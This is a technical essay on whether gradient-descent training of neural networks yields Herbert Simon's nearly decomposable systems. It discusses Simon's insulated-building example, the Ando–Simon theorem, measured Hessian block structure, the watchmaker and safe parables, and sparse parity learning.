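# Whether Gradient Descent Produces Nearly Decomposable Systems in Herbert Simon's Sense

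## Simon's nearly decomposable systems and what the idea could mean for a neural network

A nearly decomposable system is one whose variables fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak but not negligible interactions between groups. The idea comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American economist, Nobel laureate and a founder of artificial intelligence. Simon held that a large share of the complex systems in nature and society are close to this form because such systems are the ones that have time to evolve. Neural networks, which underlie most present-day AI, are also complex, but gradient descent shapes them through many small corrections, rather than evolution or part-by-part design. Whether gradient descent also produces nearly decomposable systems depends partly on evidence and partly on which of several things in a network one calls "the system".

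In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) warned that analogies between different kinds of systems can help or mislead, depending on whether the similarities are significant or superficial. He claimed only "relevance" for his theories outside the behavioural sciences, and thought "application" too strong a term.

### Complexity, hierarchy and span

Simon defined a complex system, roughly, as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Even for someone who knows the properties of every part and the laws by which the parts interact, inferring the properties of the whole takes serious work.

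Simon used "hierarchy" to mean a system of interrelated subsystems, each of which is itself a hierarchy, down to some lowest level that the investigator treats as elementary. A hierarchy does not need a chain of command. A company with one is a hierarchy, but so is a book, and so is an animal, whose organs consist of tissues and whose tissues consist of cells. The number of subsystems into which a system divides at a given level is its span. A diamond has an enormous span at the level of the crystal, which consists of a vast number of carbon atoms, and Simon called such a hierarchy flat. His evolutionary argument did not distinguish between flat hierarchies and those of moderate span, so a network of thousands of tiny parts would satisfy it as well as a network of ten large ones.

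Simon's general criterion for identifying the parts of a system was how intensely its elements interact. In a cell the parts are easy to see, because the organelles sit in visibly different places, like raisins in a cake. The parts of a social group are harder to see, so Simon proposed to observe who interacts with whom, and how often. The same criterion covers most physical systems, since things that interact strongly in them also lie close together. He named nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions to this link with distance, because they carry strong and very specific interactions over long distances. An artificial neural network is a similar exception. In its simplest form, the order of the elements within a layer is arbitrary, so only the strength of their connections can show which of them belong together.

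### The building with insulated rooms

A thin gas is decomposable because its molecules hardly affect one another, and a physicist can treat each as independent. When the gas is compressed, it becomes nearly decomposable, because the forces between molecules begin to matter but remain far weaker than the forces that hold each molecule together.

Simon's main illustration is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If cubicles *i* and *j* share a wall, heat flows between them at a rate r<sub>ij</sub> for each degree of difference in their temperatures. The figure that Simon drew up has eight cubicles in three rooms, A, B and C:

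| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A3** | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **C1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | – | 100 | 0 |
| **C2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | – | 100 |
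| **C3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 | – |

Every large entry lies in one of three square blocks along the diagonal. Simon used a small number, ε, as the upper bound on the entries outside the blocks. Here ε is 2, compared with 100 for the entries inside. A cubicle's coupling is the strength of its interaction with everything outside its own room. Cubicle B1, in the middle room, has a coupling of 6, the sum of its four links to other rooms, while its single link inside the room is 100.

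Suppose that at first the temperatures differ widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later each room has nearly evened out, but the rooms may still differ a good deal from one another. Several days later the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Simon put the general result in two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the short-run behaviour of the others. In the long run, each subsystem's behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Once a room has evened out, a single thermometer in it is enough, because the next room responds to its average temperature and not to the temperature of each cubicle. Ando and Simon had already proved, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), that both propositions hold for any dynamic system with a matrix of this form.

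### Why the form needs explaining

Simon remarked that matrices with this property describe "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable", and that the smaller ε must be, the fewer there are. As a rough illustration, suppose a coin toss decides whether the link between each pair of the eight cubicles is strong or weak. Of the 28 pairs, 21 are in different rooms, and the chance that all 21 links are weak is about one in two million. If the observer can regroup the cubicles into rooms of three, three and two in any of the 280 possible ways, the chance that at least one grouping works is still below one in 7,000. For a hundred cubicles in ten rooms, the probability has more than a thousand zeros after the decimal point.

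Nearly decomposable systems are common. Employees deal mostly with people in their own department. Chemical bonds inside a molecule are much stronger than the forces between molecules. Prices depend to a significant extent on the prices of a few other goods and on a few aggregates, though Simon made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors. He thought systems in which everything affects everything else about equally were rare.

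Simon's explanation was that a system takes far less time to assemble when it grows out of stable, partly built pieces, which he illustrated with a parable of two watchmakers. Forty years later, Simon (2002) added in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster under mutation and natural selection than others do. But he had acknowledged in 1962 that the world may look hierarchic partly because complex systems without a hierarchy escape our observation and understanding.

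Others doubt that near decomposability is as general as Simon supposed. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, describes a continuum from aggregate systems, whose parts separate completely, to integrated ones, whose parts cannot be separated at all. He argues that cognitive scientists must give up the assumption that brains lie near the aggregate end. He quotes Levins, who around 1970 described systems whose components evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". One can divide such a system in many ways, and no division is plainly the right one.

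Even when a system has real groups, someone has to find them. The rows of Simon's matrix are already sorted by room, and shuffling them would hide the blocks without changing the building. In *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, Yang (2025) notes that real matrices are seldom in block form. Yang therefore sorts the links by order of magnitude, joining the most strongly linked elements first and then treating each cluster as a single element at the next level. Yang divided 139 industries of Guangdong province into five levels this way and calculated that a 10% rise in farm prices would noticeably affect only 18 industries, including farming. Yang chose the cut-offs between levels by trial and error, adjusting them until the grouping gave satisfactory insight. This is sensible for tracing price rises, but it is a poor way to find out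 whether groups exist at all. Anyone who groups the elements of a neural network faces the same temptation to adjust the grouping until it looks satisfactory.

### What gradient descent does to a neural network

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula made of simple elements called units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, later layers take in the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the output. The weights are the network's main parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives their number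 as anywhere from millions to trillions.

Training normally starts from random weights. The loss is the number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on its training data. For each weight, a computer works out the slope of the loss, that is, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if this weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent then changes every weight *w* at once by the rule

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

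where L is the loss and η a small step size, and repeats the calculation from the new position. Taken together, these changes are a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of the same sort on a narrower body of data. An engineer might take a network that has learned from text in general and continue its training on medical questions, so that gradient descent begins from useful weights and not from random ones.

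### Three systems in one network

Simon's definition needs variables and a measure of how strongly they interact. A network offers at least three choices.

Simon's idea can be applied to the learning process, with the weights as the variables and training time as time. Two weights interact if moving one changes the slope of the loss along the other, and so changes how gradient descent will update it. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂w<sub>i</sub>∂w<sub>j</sub>, measures this interaction for every pair, and near any given point in training it plays the same role as the heat coefficients in the building. If its large entries fall into blocks, Simon's propositions imply that each group of weights would settle almost on its own, and that the groups would affect one another only slowly and through aggregates. Unlike the walls of the building, though, the Hessian can change as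 the weights move.

When a trained network runs, its weights stay fixed and its activations are the variables. In a nearly decomposable network, units would be strongly connected within groups and weakly connected between them. Simon's idea is hard to apply to the simplest networks, because a signal passes through the layers once and there is no long run in which anything could even out. Yang distinguishes nearly decomposable structure from nearly decomposable behaviour, and blocks in the matrix of connections are structure. The nearest equivalent to Simon's second proposition would be that one group of units receives only a summary of what another has computed, which finding the blocks does not show.

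The weight changes made by fine-tuning a trained network can be treated as another system. One can fine-tune the network separately on two tasks, starting from the same original weights each time, and then add both sets of changes to the original. The two sets interact weakly if each affects the network's outputs only on inputs from its own task. If one set worsens performance on the other's task, this is called interference. Here too, time plays no part, and the strength of the interaction is how much the effect of one set of changes depends on whether the other is present.

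Much of the research that takes neural networks apart studies their activations. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) object in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* that this reveals little about the mechanisms that compute those activations. Their method looks for parts of a network as directions in weight space, chosen so that a few are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one example.

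A network can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. Here is a small invented case. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, a·x₁ + b·x₂ and c·x₁ + d·x₂, with nothing in between. The right answers are the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂. In the training data the two inputs vary independently around zero, each with variance 1. The loss, taken as half the average squared error, then works out as

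L = ½[(a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (c − 1)² + (d + 1)²].

Each term of the loss contains only one weight, so the Hessian is zero off the diagonal and each of the four weights moves to its target independently of the others. The learning process is therefore fully decomposable, but the computation it produces is not even nearly decomposable. The final weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so each input affects both outputs with equal strength, and any division of the network into two parts cuts strong links.

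If we fine-tune this network on cases where x₁ = x₂ until its first output rises from 2x₁ to 3x₁, gradient descent adds 0.5 to both *a* and *b*. When x₂ = −x₁, the two additions cancel and the first output doesn't change. When x₂ = 0, the first output rises from x₁ to 1.5x₁. So whether the weight changes interfere with the other job depends on which inputs that job uses.

The verdict on the computation is also open to question, because it depends on how the inputs are described. If we use their sum and difference instead of x₁ and x₂, each output depends on only one of the two new variables. Simon made a similar point about complexity in general, which he thought depends critically on how one describes a structure.

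### Does training favour weakly linked parts, and do trained networks have them?

Simon treated these two questions as one, and for nature he had little choice. He argued that hierarchies are common because they form faster. With a neural network, researchers can follow the weights through training and then read every weight and activation of the finished product. An entangled network therefore cannot escape observation in the way Simon feared, though researchers may well fail to understand it. Training starts from random weights, among which block structure is vanishingly rare, so if the trained network has blocks, the training procedure, the data or the designer's wiring must have produced them.

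Gradient descent itself would be responsible only in the first of these cases, and there are reasons to doubt that it strongly favours near decomposability. Furman, in a forum comment on simplicity in neural networks, observes that gradient descent has access only to the current implementation and its immediate neighbourhood in parameter space. A neat division into parts that lies far from the current weights therefore does not affect training, however good it would be. Gradient descent also adjusts the weights together at every step, so a trained network plausibly belongs to Levins's class of systems whose parts took shape together. But such a preference could exist and still leave little trace if it were weak and the initial random entanglement were large.

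A trained network could also have weakly linked parts because its designer wired them separately or penalized links between them, rather than because the training procedure prefers such parts. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used such a penalty in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They sorted the units of already trained networks into clusters, found the clusters "highly enmeshed", and then trained networks with an extra loss term that rewards clusters for not interacting. Their target was stricter than Simon's, since nearly decomposable parts do interact a little, so a network could miss it and still have a small ε.

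## How weak coupling separates the short run from the long run

Simon's two propositions about the building summarise a theorem about linear systems, in which the state at each moment is a fixed matrix times the state a moment earlier. Ando and Simon wanted to justify studying one part of an economy while ignoring its weak links to the rest. Near a minimum of the loss, a neural network in training behaves much like a linear system, with the Hessian in place of the matrix. We can therefore use the theorem to work out how a Hessian with blocks would affect learning, and what else the Hessian would need for the short run to separate from the long run.

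### A block-diagonal matrix and a small remainder

Let x(t) be the list of all the variables at time t, with x(t + 1) = A·x(t). Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, restate the result by splitting the matrix in two:

A = B + εC.

B has nonzero entries only in square blocks along its diagonal, so under B alone the groups would never affect one another. C contains the remaining links, and the small number ε scales them down.

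The motion of a linear system is a sum of patterns, which are the eigenvectors of its matrix. Each pattern keeps its shape and shrinks or grows at every step by a fixed factor, its eigenvalue. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at each step, while one with 0.99 takes about 69 steps to halve.

An isolated room has one pattern with eigenvalue 1, a uniform temperature, which lasts forever because no heat can leave. Its other patterns are uneven temperatures inside the room, which die out fast. A building of *m* isolated rooms therefore has *m* eigenvalues equal to 1. Ando and Simon showed that the eigenvalues of A can be made as close as we like to those of B by making ε small enough. When the rooms are weakly linked, one eigenvalue is still exactly 1 because the building loses no heat, *m* − 1 are just below 1, and the rest are well below it. The *m* − 1 eigenvalues just below 1 belong to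 slowly fading temperature differences between rooms.

### Four cubicles in a row

Take four cubicles in a row. The first two form room A and the last two form room B. The exchange rate is 1 between the cubicles of a room and 0.01 through the wall between the rooms:

dT₁/dt = −(T₁ − T₂)

dT₂/dt = −(T₂ − T₁) − 0.01(T₂ − T₃)

dT₃/dt = −0.01(T₃ − T₂) − (T₃ − T₄)

dT₄/dt = −(T₄ − T₃)

In continuous time, the eigenvalues of the matrix of exchange rates are rates of decay, and here they are 0, about 0.00995, 2 and about 2.01. The first corresponds to a uniform temperature throughout the building, the second to a difference between the rooms, and the other two to differences inside the rooms. Over one time unit, these patterns are multiplied by 1, 0.990, 0.135 and 0.134 respectively. Differences inside the rooms therefore decay about 200 times faster than the difference between them.

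If the cubicles start at 30, 10, 10 and 6 degrees, their temperatures are:

| Time | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 19.91 | 19.80 | 8.18 | 8.11 |
| 300 | 14.31 | 14.30 | 13.70 | 13.69 |

With a perfectly insulating wall between the rooms, the temperatures at time 3 would be 20.02, 19.98, 8.00 and 8.00 degrees. Ignoring the weak link causes an error of less than 0.2 degrees in the short run. By time 300 the error would be large, because isolated rooms would still be at 20 and 8 degrees.

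For the long run there is a smaller system with one variable per room. Let X<sub>A</sub> and X<sub>B</sub> be the average temperatures of the rooms. The flow through the wall is about 0.01(X<sub>A</sub> − X<sub>B</sub>), and two cubicles share it, so

dX<sub>A</sub>/dt = −0.005(X<sub>A</sub> − X<sub>B</sub>),

and the same with the letters exchanged for room B. Starting from averages of 20 and 8, these two equations give 14.30 and 13.70 at time 300, within 0.01 degrees of the true averages. In general one finds the link from group J to group I by adding up all the links between their members, after weighting each member of J by its share of the group's total when J is at rest.

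The theorem divides the motion into four stages. Here each room evens out by about time 2 or 3. The rooms then stay near their own averages, and at time 10 they are still about 11 degrees apart, compared with 12 at the start. After that they slowly exchange heat, and by time 500 they differ by less than a tenth of a degree and the building is practically at rest. Shpak and colleagues point out that each room can be studied separately only until the exchange between rooms matters, and that its average is enough to describe it only after the room has evened out. Both halves of Simon's idea therefore hold only in the interval between.

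One can also use the short run to find unknown groups. In *Stochastic Data Clustering*, Meyer and Wessell (2010) start such a process on the data, wait for the short run to end, and group items with nearly equal values. Similarly, the temperatures at time 3 are enough to work out which cubicles share a room. Their method is related to the spectral clustering that researchers have applied to the weights of trained networks.

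### How weak is weak enough

Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, explain that "sufficiently weak" depends on the accuracy one wants. For any standard short of exactness, some nonzero coupling is weak enough. Meyer and Wessell likewise set no threshold. They measure the share of total connection strength that crosses between groups, about 0.5% for the four cubicles, and treat this number as meaningful only in comparison with others.

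Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the approximation to three quantities: the maximum degree of coupling between the groups, how well conditioned each group is, and how far each group is from being decomposable itself. His systems are stochastic, so the matrix entries are probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019) gives the formula for the maximum degree of coupling, which adds up each state's links outside its group, as for cubicle B1, and takes the largest total. Simon's ε in the building was a bound on each single link, so a system with many weak links can have a tiny ε in his sense and a large one in Courtois's.

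Suppose every cubicle exchanges heat at rate 1 with each of the nine others in its room and at rate 0.001 with every cubicle elsewhere. In a building with two rooms, the rates of a cubicle's links outside its room add up to 0.01, and those of its links inside add up to 9. Temperature differences inside a room decay at a rate of 10.01 and differences between rooms at 0.02, which is 500 times slower. In a building with 1,000 such rooms, each link is as weak as before, but the rates of a cubicle's outside links add up to 9.99, more than the total for its inside links. Differences inside a room now decay at 19.99 and differences between rooms at 10, only half as fast, so the short run is barely separate from the long run. A network with billions of weights can also have a very large number of weak links, which could add up in the same way.

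The separation also depends on the links inside each group. If we lower the exchange rate between the first two cubicles from 1 to 0.01, the coupling out of room A is as weak as before. But room A's slowest internal difference now decays at about 0.028, only four times the building's rate of 0.007, so room A no longer behaves as one group. A group is well conditioned if small changes in its entries change its eigenvalues and resting state only slightly.

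Small changes to the weak links can have large effects in the long run. Suppose a system jumps at random among states in two groups and leaves either group with probability 0.001 per step, so it spends half its time in each. Raising one of these probabilities to 0.002 changes each transition probability by at most 0.001, but the system now spends a third of its time in one group and two thirds in the other. Barlow, in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods*, notes that such systems are very sensitive to small changes according to standard theory, but shows that they are usually well behaved when the changes have a suitable structure. Weak links also do not guarantee an accurate aggregate. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) gives an example with very weak links between the groups in which the aggregate's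 error is as large as the general bound for any grouping allows.

### One-way influence and evolving populations

Fisher and Ando also describe an extension in which one set of variables may strongly influence another, provided that the second has little influence on the first. Their example is a series of arms races, in which the countries in one race also respond to the weapons held in another. They call such a system nearly decomposable, and Simon's kind, with weak links in both directions, nearly *completely* decomposable. In both kinds, the variables within a set come to move in proportion to one another, so a single index can represent the set. They caution that both theorems were strictly known to hold only for linear relations, though Fisher had since extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems.

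Shpak and colleagues applied the theorem to evolution, treating the frequency of each genotype in a population as a variable and mutation and selection as the links between variables. They expected a population to gather quickly around the nearest fitness peak and to cross the valleys between peaks much more slowly. A wide range of cases met the theorem's conditions when the mutation rate was low enough, though some met them only trivially. The conditions were hard to meet when genotypes recombine, as in sexual reproduction. The equations are usually written in a nonlinear form, but for populations with one copy of each gene, Shpak and colleagues made them linear by tracking absolute numbers instead of proportions. In general, no such change of variables makes the equations for training linear, so the matrix there is at best a local approximation.

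### The Hessian as the coupling matrix of learning

Suppose the weights are close to a minimum of the loss, and let δ be the list of differences between the current weights and their values at the minimum. The slope of the loss is zero at the minimum and close to Hδ nearby, where H is the Hessian at the minimum. Gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the error by the rule

δ ← δ − ηHδ,

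and for small steps this becomes

dδ/dt = −Hδ.

The weights follow the same equation as the cubicle temperatures, with H in place of the matrix of exchange rates, so blocks in H would let groups of weights settle almost independently. *Layers Matter* (Moser, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the layers of a network. When the entries of H linking different layers are zero, each layer's path depends only on its own starting gradient and its own block of H.

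In Simon's building, an isolated room keeps its heat, so its average temperature can change only through the weak links between rooms, and this slow change makes up the long run. A block of weights has no such conserved quantity. If every direction within each block has a curvature well above ε, all the weights settle before the coupling matters, and there is no second stage. Real Hessians tend to have the opposite problem of too many slow directions. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists many studies that found a few large eigenvalues and a "bulk" of others, and the bulk usually lies close to zero. A group of weights would then have many slow directions left after its fast ones had settled, and a single aggregate could not represent them.

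The Hessian can change a lot during training. Moser and colleagues measured the largest curvature of each part of ResNet-50, an image classifier. At random initialisation, this value rose from about 301 in the first layers to about 127,000 in the last. After training, the last layer had the lowest value, 23.5. Blocks found near the minimum therefore may not describe the earlier part of training, when most of the learning takes place. For some simple networks, the whole course of training can be solved exactly without assuming that the weights are near a minimum.

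Because H is symmetric, two weights always affect each other's slopes equally, so Fisher and Ando's one-way influence cannot arise in plain gradient descent near a minimum. Symmetry also gives every Hessian a full set of independent directions, its eigenvectors, along which the errors decay without affecting one another. Each eigenvector usually mixes weights from all over the network, so we can't infer from this independence how strongly groups of weights are coupled. Different speeds of learning don't show that groups are weakly coupled either. In the six image networks that Moser and colleagues measured, the largest curvature differed between parts of the same network by factors of 22 to 195, enough to make some parts settle much faster than others even without weak links.

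### What measured Hessians look like

The best evidence for blocks is at the level of individual units. Dong and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer between input and output, and grouped the weights by the unit they feed into. Within each layer the Hessian was close to block-diagonal at the start of training and remained so throughout. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes an older explanation based on cross-entropy, the loss commonly used for classification. Cross-entropy multiplies the links between units by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, and this factor shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Dong and colleagues reply that the same factor multiplies the blocks, so it cannot make the links small relative to them. They attribute the block structure to the number of classes C that the network chooses among. In language models C is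 the size of the vocabulary, often over 10,000. They proved for random initial weights that the ratio of the links to the blocks falls as 1/C in the output layer and as 1/√C in the hidden layer.

The simplest case, a network with no hidden layer, shows where the 1/C comes from. There, cross-entropy multiplies the block for class *i* by p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) and the link between classes *i* and *j* by −p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>. If all classes are equally likely, each link is 1/(C − 1) as large as the block. The sizes of the C − 1 links therefore add up to the size of the block, so by Courtois's measure the coupling does not weaken as C grows. This measure is too pessimistic here, because the links reinforce one another in only one of C directions, when the weights of all classes move together. That movement shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.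 In all other directions the classes learn independently.

The weights into one unit form a very small part, and a network built of such parts would be what Simon called a flat hierarchy. Larger parts, such as layers, look much less separate. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with cross-entropy, the links between the two layers started with a striped pattern that faded with training, but these networks had only eight hidden units. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports dense links between distant layers in deeper networks at random initialisation.

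Moser and colleagues assume a block-diagonal Hessian in their main argument, which concerns how to train a network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. They test the assumption by measuring links between layers in six trained networks. Their measure, ρ, is the strength of the link between two blocks divided by the geometric mean of the blocks' largest curvatures. It is 0 when two layers do not interact, and they treat 0.3 as a workable limit. The average ρ between neighbouring parts ranged from 0.76 to 1.34 across the six networks, and no division of ResNet-50 that they tried brought it below 0.9. In the two networks where they measured every pair, distant parts were on average more strongly linked than neighbouring ones, though they attribute part of this to the way ρ is normalised. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) warns that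 normalising a similar measure can hide the absolute scale of the interaction.

At a minimum, a link cannot exceed the geometric mean of the curvatures it joins, so ρ cannot be above 1. Unless the estimates are off, these networks were therefore not at a minimum of the loss that Moser and colleagues used. That would not be surprising, since they took networks trained on one collection of photographs and evaluated them on 32 random samples with an output layer for 100 classes. They therefore measured strong coupling at a point where the equation dδ/dt = −Hδ does not strictly apply.

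The same group ran a more direct test that does not use ρ. They trained networks on a second task, recorded how the weights moved, and used the Hessian to calculate how much this movement would raise the loss on the first task. They then repeated the calculation with the links between layers removed. On average, the blocks alone gave 71% of the full figure in ResNet-18 and 50% in ResNet-50, while the result for a small third network was too noisy to use. Moser and colleagues maintain that the block-diagonal structure holds qualitatively, but this seems generous when the blocks miss half of the effect in ResNet-50. Their bound on the error also grows with the number of layers, for the same reason as in the example of the building with 1,000 rooms. The largest network, ViT-L/16, had the weakest links between neighbours but the loosest bound, because it has 26 parts.

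For language models the full Hessian is far too large to compute. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) sampled 100 weights from each of seven matrices in every layer of LLaMA3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The diagonal entries were orders of magnitude larger than the off-diagonal ones, and the paper treats the off-diagonal entries as negligible. Their small size doesn't justify this, because there are so many of them. If the typical off-diagonal entry were a ten-thousandth of a diagonal one and random in sign, the off-diagonal part of the full Hessian would still have a largest eigenvalue of about 18 times a diagonal entry. The sample also left out interactions between layers.

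*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov, 2026) estimates those links in four language models with 350 million to 7 billion weights. It approximates the Hessian by the Fisher matrix, the average product of the slopes for each pair of weights, and then compresses that matrix. On a test network small enough for an exact calculation, the compressed version captured only 42% of the true Hessian, measured by the squares of its entries. In the language models, the estimated links between attention and feed-forward layers were marked. The strongest usually connected the value projection, a matrix that determines what information an attention layer passes on, to the feed-forward layers that follow.

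To check that these links were real, Yusupov and colleagues damaged layers by rounding their weights to four bits. Damaging two strongly linked layers together raised perplexity by more than the sum of the increases from damaging each alone, which they took as proof of an interaction. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the joint increase would exceed that sum even if the two layers did not interact. If the loss starts at 3 and each kind of damage adds 0.5 independently, perplexity rises by 13 for each alone and by 34.5 for both. Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. After they damaged all the feed-forward layers, retraining the value projections repaired more of the harm than retraining the other attention matrices they tried.

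All of these measurements use groups defined by the architecture, such as units, layers or blocks of layers. There could still be weakly coupled groups that contain weights from several layers, and measuring the links between whole layers would not reveal them.

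## The watchmakers, the clicking safe and the stages of training

Simon's explanation for why hierarchies are so common concerns how complex systems form, so it might apply to a neural network whatever its Hessian looks like at the end of training. He illustrated it with two watchmakers and a safe. The safe is the better model of gradient descent, but it gives less support to the idea that the finished network consists of separate parts.

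### Hora and Tempus

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again from single parts. Hora puts ten parts together into a unit that holds together, ten of these units into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. He loses only the unit he is working on when he answers the phone, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

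Simon supposed that the phone rings with probability *p* = 0.01 while a watchmaker is adding any one part. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without a call, which happens about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora needs 111 assemblies per watch, and about nine attempts in ten succeed. Simon estimated how much longer Tempus takes by multiplying three ratios:

1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>/0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 4,000.

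Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies as Tempus for each watch. At each interruption, Tempus loses an average of 100 assembled parts and Hora loses about five. A third ratio compares how many attempts each man needs per completed assembly.

The expected time can also be worked out exactly. Let E<sub>k</sub> be the average number of additions, including interrupted ones, that it takes to get *k* parts together. A watchmaker must first get *k* − 1 parts together and then make one more addition, and with probability *p* the phone rings and he is back at the beginning. So E<sub>k</sub> = E<sub>k−1</sub> + 1 + pE<sub>k</sub>, which gives

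E<sub>n</sub> = ((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1)/p.

Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs 10.57 per assembly and 1,174 per watch, so the true ratio is about 2,000, half of Simon's. Simon's ratio is too high because his formula uses five additions for Hora's average attempt. Hora loses about five parts when the phone interrupts him, but nine attempts in ten run to the end and take all ten additions. The average is 9.6, and with that figure Simon's formula agrees with the exact one.

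Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of a call per part | Tempus | Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,974 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |

If nobody calls, Tempus is the faster of the two, because he doesn't have to join subassemblies together.

### The safe with ten dials

A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100<sup>10</sup> combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly must try about half of them on average, or 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one, in about 50 trials each, or 500 in all.

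Simon used the safe to describe how people solve problems. A cue that signals progress, such as a useful intermediate step in a proof, plays the same role there as a stable subassembly in evolution. He noted that the saving is much larger than Hora's because the burglar has to search for the right combination, while the parts of a watch come together in the right order. He was unsure which was the better model of biological evolution. He thought the watchmakers gave an "exceedingly conservative" estimate of the saving, and the safe perhaps too high an estimate.

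Another difference matters more for neural networks. Hora's method protects finished work against loss, whereas the burglar lacks information about each dial separately and is in no danger of losing anything.

### What corresponds to what in training

In a neural network, a part could be a weight or, on a larger scale, a unit. A stable subassembly would be a group of weights that already does something useful. Gradient descent holds such a group in place, because if one of its weights drifts, the loss rises and the gradient pushes the weight back.

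Ordinary training has no obvious equivalent of the phone call. An engineer can stop a run, save the weights and resume a month later without losing anything. Nearly everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. This randomness makes the weights wobble but does not return them to their starting values. If *p* is close to zero, the parable gives no reason to expect subassemblies.

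The gradient is more like a click, because at every step it gives a separate signal for every weight at once. A burglar who could turn all ten dials on every trial and hear each one click separately would need about 91 trials on average before the last dial clicked. The gradient is more informative than a click, since it also shows which way to turn. But each of Simon's dials clicks at its correct setting wherever the others stand, whereas the slope for one weight generally depends on the other weights. For some tasks there is almost no slope until several weights are right together. How quickly gradient descent learns should therefore depend on whether the task provides a useful slope before that point, and researchers have studied tasks that differ in this respect.

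### Parities, where a partly right guess earns nothing

In the sparse parity problem, an input is a list of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is the product of *k* of them. The learner isn't told which *k*. Suppose the answer is x₁x₂x₃. The guess x₁x₂x₄ includes two of the three correct inputs, but it matches the answer exactly half the time, the same as x₇x₈x₉, which includes none. Only the complete set does better than chance, so a partly correct guess gives no sign of progress, as with a safe whose dials don't click when they are set correctly.

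Neural networks learn it anyway. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of networks with up to 30 inputs and *k* up to 4, and SGD solved every case in at least some runs. Most networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think this was not a blind search that finally succeeded. None of a million runs succeeded very early, as a few would have in a blind search. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and hardly on which examples came up. And the weights moved steadily towards the solution before the error rate improved.

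The networks were following a very faint signal, like the clicks of Simon's safe. Barak and colleagues analyze a single unit whose weights all start at 1, with a loss that rewards its output for agreeing with the answer. The slope of the loss is slightly steeper for the *k* inputs that matter than for the others. With 31 inputs, the two slopes are 0.072 and 0.0025 when *k* = 2, and 0.0025 and 0.0003 when *k* = 4. Distinguishing the steeper slope from the randomness of the examples requires averaging over about 100 examples in the first case and about 80,000 in the second. With n inputs, the number of examples grows as n<sup>k−1</sup>. SGD therefore makes gradual progress, but the time it takes grows with *k* much as it would in a search through all sets of *k* inputs.

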